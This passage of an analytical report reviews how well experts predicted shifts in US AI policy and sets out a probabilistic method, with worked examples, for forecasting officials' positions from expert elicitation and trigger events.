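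### Direction, timing, people and instrument

| Change | Direction | Timing | People | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Right | 19 months ahead, with no date for the controls | Some experts took office | Right on equipment, too cautious on chips |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Right | Little or no lead | Company heads already had access | None proposed |
| Deregulation, 2025 | Wrong | Missed | Depended on an election | Wrong |
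| Alarm in Congress, 2026 | Right | Years early | Partly right | No law yet |
| White House accord, 2026 | Partly right | Missed | Missed | Weaker than most experts wanted |

The experts' record of predicting whether policymakers would become more or less concerned about AI overstates their foresight. AI safety researchers nearly always predicted or demanded more concern, so they were bound to be right when concern rose and wrong when it fell. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have done as well by answering "more concern" to every question since 2013.

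Experts did worst on timing. The extinction statement came 40 months before Congress became alarmed, and for part of that time policy moved the other way. Their basic message barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so no survey of their opinions could have shown when politicians would react to it. A forecaster watching for incidents such as the Hugging Face hack would at least have had a few weeks' notice.

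The January list offers an unusual chance to test a forecast of which members of Congress would lead on AI safety. Reports from September name 13 members, seven representatives and six senators, as sponsors or negotiators of the main safety bills. Five of the 13 (Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran), or 38%, were on the January list, which covered only about 4% of Congress. Members who had spoken early were therefore far more likely than others to lead in September. But the list did not include Cruz, Thune, Klobuchar or Obernolte, whose bills had some of the better prospects. It was better at identifying committed advocates than the people whose agreement a law would need.

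Expert preferences were a poor predictor of the form the policy would take. Nearly all the national-security professionals whom the Institute for Security and Technology asked about standards that summer wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI, but the White House settled for voluntary promises. Precedent would have been a better guide. In July 2023, the Biden administration was under similar pressure and also began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, which included outside testing. Biden issued a binding order about three months later. By the start of December 2026, only nine weeks had passed since Trump's accord.

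## How can a forecast of policy positions be built from expert opinion?

AI safety researchers gave much the same warnings in 2023, 2025 and 2026, while policymakers' positions changed direction twice. Over that period, the officeholders changed and new events occurred. A forecaster can account for both by listing who might hold a particular office, estimating how likely each person is to support a policy with and without some trigger event, and weighting those estimates by the chance of each scenario. Expert opinion helps to estimate several of these inputs but is no longer the forecast itself.

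### Define the position, the office and the date

*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes three steps in a forecast: defining a question with clear criteria for the answer, giving a number, and checking afterwards whose number was most accurate. Nobody can score forecasts on the question "Will the American government come to support AI licensing?", because people could argue indefinitely about what counts as the government or as support.

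A version that meets this standard might be "Will the US commerce secretary in office on December 31, 2030 have said publicly, since taking the job, that companies need government approval before releasing their most capable AI models?" Speeches, interviews and testimony would count, but silence and leaked memos would not.

Published questions show how much detail the criteria need. In Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a measure counts only if it places at least one new "AI safety requirement" on a private developer or deployer, and the question defines that phrase. By contrast, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included a question on whether a law would "substantively" regulate AI before January 1, 2026. Without a further definition, two fair-minded people could score that question differently.

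Both questions are about government action, which is harder to get than an official's support. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports low expectations that the federal government will adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years.

### Start from no change

If the current secretary has never supported such a rule, the persistence forecast is 0%, and a forecaster needs a reason to go higher. The secretary may be replaced, may change position in response to an event, or may change position without one. The forecaster estimates the probability of each in later steps. A forecaster who can't say which of these is likely should keep the forecast close to 0%.

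### List who may hold the office

The simplest list has one entry per party. Market prices are usually a better source than policy experts for each party's chance of winning. There will be a busy market on which party wins the presidency in 2028, but probably not on who will be commerce secretary in 2030. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared prices on the betting site Polymarket with forecasts by eight AI models on 293 questions. The prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.195 for the best model. Newer models have since outperformed all eight, so the gap may be smaller now.

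Forecasters can learn more from policy experts by asking them whom each party would appoint. Someone who has worked in a party's last two administrations may be able to name half a dozen plausible candidates, several of whom will already have said something about AI.

### Choose an event that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding such events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Staff then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. For example, the vague worry that AI systems might take control away from citizens became a list that included AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

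Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each event's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn from finding out whether the event happens. This value is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a good deal. The most informative event was large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response. Finding out whether it happens would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites.

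Only eight people rated the questions, and some of their answers were snap judgements, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But it was sensible to have experts suggest the events, question writers make them scorable, and people with good forecasting records supply the probabilities.

AI models may eventually do the experts' work for less money. When Dai and colleagues had models propose intermediate questions, even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. But scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability, so current models probably do better.

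A forecaster also has to decide how broadly to define the event. Fifty deaths caused by AI would probably change a commerce secretary's mind more than an employee's public resignation would, but resignations are much more common. A definition that covers both makes the event more likely and its average effect smaller.

### Ask about support with and without the event

Asking officials, or people who know them, whether an accident would make the officials more supportive of a rule will probably exaggerate the accident's effect. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, used experiments to show that such questions overstate change, partly because people answer with what they already think. In a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Many of them probably meant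 that they supported him anyway.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking for the person's opinion in each situation separately, then subtracting one answer from the other. In their experiments this method was much more accurate, although people were still sometimes wrong about what they would have thought. For the commerce secretary, the forecaster would ask how likely a secretary from a given party is to support the approval rule if the accident has happened, and how likely if it hasn't.

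The number of questions grows quickly when a forecast covers several parties and events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a method that medical specialists found easier than any they had used before. Each question paired a short written description of a situation with a scale marked in both words and numbers, and the specialists started with the probabilities they found easiest. Even so, the interviews took two hours every two weeks for about two months, which few serving officials would tolerate.

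*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject rather than their training in statistics, and asking about things they might observe directly. For example, a former chief of staff has watched secretaries answer senators' questions after a disaster, but has never observed a "level of regulatory support". The article also found little evidence for almost all of the available choices of method, so its recommendations are closer to good practice than to established fact.

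### The calculation

For each group $g$ that might hold the office, let $T$ be the trigger event and $S$ the office-holder's support for the policy. The forecast is

$$P(S) = \sum_g P(g)\,\big[P(T)\,P(S \mid g, T) + P(\text{no } T)\,P(S \mid g, \text{no } T)\big].$$

In the invented figures below, each party is equally likely to hold the office, and the event has a 60% chance of happening whichever party governs.

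| | Support if the event happens | Support if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Party B | 60% | 20% | 44% |

Party A's figure is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, and Party B's is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. Each party has a 50% chance of winning office, so the forecast is the average of the two figures, 59%.

In Povaddo's survey of American policy insiders, 92% wanted stronger regulation of AI, and a reader might have used that figure as a forecast. If the right figure is 59%, a forecast of 92% has an expected Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 59% and the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The insiders had also endorsed something much vaguer than a rule requiring approval before release. Still, their answers suggest that both parties could find qualified people who favour more regulation, which is a reason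 not to set any of the four support figures at zero.

### Which input matters most?

The next table lowers one input at a time by 30 percentage points.

| Input changed | New forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Chance of the event, from 60% to 30% | 47% |
| Party A's chance of office, from 50% to 20% | 50% |
| Party A's support after the event, from 90% to 60% | 50% |
| Party B's support after the event, from 60% to 30% | 50% |
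| Party A's support without the event, from 50% to 20% | 53% |

The chance of the event matters most here because the event adds 40 points to support in both parties, while the parties differ by only 30 points. The difference between the parties could easily matter more for a policy that divides them more. The 60% chance assigned to the event may be too high, since the institute's expert panel forecasts imply only about a 31% chance of a major AI accident by 2035, five years after the date in the question.

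The value of information gives a similar ranking. Dai and colleagues measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p$ is 50%. In this example, learning in advance whether the event will happen would remove about 12% of the uncertainty on average, and learning which party will govern would remove about 7%. Learning both would remove only about 20%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how a particular person would behave in a known situation, so a forecaster may gain more from studying the likely appointees than from refining the election odds.

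### Combine the experts' estimates

Experts will disagree about the inputs, and averaging their inputs can give a different result from averaging their final forecasts. For example, two experts might forecast whether a party will support a policy, which depends partly on whether some event happens. One gives the event a 90% chance, and support a 90% chance if it happens. The other puts both at 30%. Both give support a 20% chance if the event doesn't happen. Their forecasts of support are then 83% and 23%, which average 53%. Averaging each input before doing the calculation gives 44%, because it ignores that the expert who thinks the event is more likely also expects a stronger reaction to it.

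It is better to average two experts' final forecasts if both know the whole subject. If one knows about accidents and the other about politicians, the forecaster should take each input from the expert who understands it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster who disagrees with someone else's forecast can borrow its set of events and put in their own probabilities.

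Experts can also discuss their answers before giving them. In a study of risks to New Zealand bays, this made experts more consistent but also more uncertain (*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*). Greater uncertainty may be an improvement, because political experts are often overconfident.

### Weight experts by their route to office

Expert surveys usually give every respondent equal weight, even though some are more likely than others to hold office. In a hypothetical survey of 500 people, 92% support the approval rule. The last column gives a forecaster's guess at the chance that the next appointee will come from each group.

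| Group | Number | Support | Chance of supplying the appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 350 | 98% | 5% |
| Think-tank staff | 100 | 85% | 25% |
| Former officials | 50 | 64% | 70% |

Weighting support by the last column gives

$$0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.64 \approx 71\%.$$

The 21-point drop comes entirely from giving more weight to the people who get the jobs. The weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 50 former officials now dominate the result, and the 500 answers are about as informative as 96 equally weighted ones.

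The forecaster should do this separately for each party and leave out people whom the party wouldn't hire. In 2016, for example, that would have excluded the many Republican foreign-policy professionals who publicly refused to vote for Trump. The forecaster could estimate the chances of appointment by counting what previous holders of the office did beforehand. Few offices have had enough holders for a precise estimate, so these weights will remain partly guesswork.

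This weighting suits appointed posts. For elected offices, a forecaster would do better to start with what candidates say. When estimating how an office-holder will respond, the forecaster should include the influence of experts who only advise that person.

### Update on appointments and statements

After an election, the forecast uses only the estimate for the winning party, so it falls from 59% to 44% if Party B wins. Suppose Party B's nominee for commerce secretary then tells senators that companies should need approval before release. If 60% of nominees who later support such a rule tell senators this, as do 15% of those who don't, the statement multiplies the odds by four and raises the forecast to 76%.

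Politicians' stated positions are a less reliable guide to their later votes when those positions conflict with their party's. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, compared Swiss MPs' answers to a pre-election questionnaire with their later votes on 34 matching questions. The MPs voted as they had said they would about 85% of the time. But when an MP's answer conflicted with the majority of their party group, they switched to the party's side about two-thirds of the time. New MPs were also more likely to switch than experienced ones.

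An American cabinet secretary is probably under more pressure than a Swiss legislator, because the president can dismiss a secretary at any time. A nominee's stated support for a rule should therefore change the forecast much less if the president opposes the rule than if the president is undecided.

Forecasters should also update as time passes without the event. If the event has a 60% chance of happening over four years, with the same risk each year, then after one year without it the chance for the remaining three is about 50%. This lowers the overall forecast from 59% to 55%.

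### Better panel studies

The four support figures are the weakest inputs, because hardly anyone has asked the same officials about AI before and after they took office, or before and after an accident. A panel survey, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, could supply this evidence.

It would also measure change more precisely. If two surveys each reach $n$ people, and a share $p$ supports the policy, the standard error of the change between them is roughly

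$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. With 200 officials, support near 50% and two separate samples ($\rho = 0$), the margin of error is about 10 points. If the same 200 people answer both times and $\rho$ is 0.8, it is about 4 points. Separate samples would need 1,000 people each to do as well.

Moskowitz and colleagues used data from a survey that was close to the right design. Project Vote Smart, a voter-information group, sent its questionnaire to all state and federal candidates every two years and kept a core of questions unchanged. At least 698 House candidates answered more than once, including some who hadn't yet won a seat and some who never did. A similar survey about AI could add likely appointees and senior staff, and keep following them when they changed jobs. It should ask for their views both as things stand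 and if a specified event happened, and ask separately what they expect officials to do. If an accident happened during a survey, researchers could compare the answers given just before it with those given just after.

The survey would have to run for a long time. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel, and a panel of that length that began in June 2025 would finish before the next presidential election. The survey would also need new members in each round because some future officials are still unknown. Members may stop answering when they take office, which is when their answers become most valuable.

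### Forecasts that change the policy

Publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount in *Forecasting AI Progress* that Moore's law, a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, was so successful that the semiconductor industry's association adopted it in its official roadmap. Companies could then treat the forecast as a target.

Publishing a forecast of an official's position could make that position more or less likely. A high figure might encourage supporters to lobby harder, or it might alert opponents. If every 10 points that the published figure is above 50% adds 2 points to the true chance, the forecaster in the example should publish 61% instead of 59%, because 61% stays accurate after people react to it. If every 10 points subtracts 2 instead, the forecaster should publish about 57.5%. These corrections are small,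 but they would grow if ministers began to consult the forecast. One solution is to lodge the forecast with a third party and publish it only after the date it covers has passed.

### Secret positions and strategic answers

The method can score only what officials say in public, so it would have missed Truman's secret order for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. Triggers can be secret too, like the unexplained security concern behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Most experts may not know about the incident officials are reacting to, and those who do may not be allowed to mention it.

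People also do not always say what they think. A candidate may answer a questionnaire with what voters want to hear, and Schwarz and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why members later switched positions. Dardaman and Gupta say that established experts have little incentive to risk their standing on public claims that could prove wrong. Confidential surveys reduce these pressures but make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

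### People nobody listed

McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through funders, their own networks and recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. Recruiting this way mattered little for a test of the method, but a forecaster who identifies future officials the same way will miss anyone outside those circles.

Adding a group called "someone else" partly fixes this. If there is a 20% chance that the commerce secretary will come from this group, such as a businessman or a governor with no record on AI, and such people have a 30% chance of supporting the rule, the forecast falls from 59% to 53%. The 20% and 30% are guesses, but leaving the group out means assuming that nobody in it could get the job.

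### Events that depend on politics and technology

In the example, the event was assumed to be equally likely under either party, but accidents may be more common under Party B if it regulates less. If the chance of the event is 40% under Party A and 80% under Party B, Party A's figure becomes 66% and Party B's 52%. The overall forecast remains 59%, but only because the event adds the same 40 points to support in both parties. The gap between the parties shrinks from 30 points to 14, so learning who won the election would change the forecast much less than before.

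This dependence also makes it easy to misjudge the event's effect. With the new figures, support is 70% across the futures in which the accident happens and 42.5% across those in which it doesn't. This 27.5-point gap is smaller than the 40 points the accident adds whichever party governs, because accidents now happen more often under the less supportive party. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) distinguishes conditioning on an event from intervening to make it happen. Conditioning removes every future in which the event doesn't happen and rescales the rest, which changes the odds on who governs. Intervening makes the event happen at its own point in the tree without changing the earlier odds. Forecasters need to use conditioning, but intervening is the right calculation for advocates who want to know what a public demonstration of a dangerous system would achieve.

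Technical progress causes a similar problem. Suppose the event has a 90% chance if AI advances quickly and a 30% chance if it advances slowly. If the two speeds are equally likely, the event's chance is 60%, as in the example. Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. If the chance of fast progress is 80% rather than 50%, the event's chance rises to 78% and the forecast rises to 66%.

But fast progress could also make officials more reluctant to restrict AI, because they would have more to lose by falling behind China. If this reluctance lowered support by 10 points in every situation, the forecast would be 58%, almost the same as the original, so correcting only the chance of an accident would have made the forecast worse.
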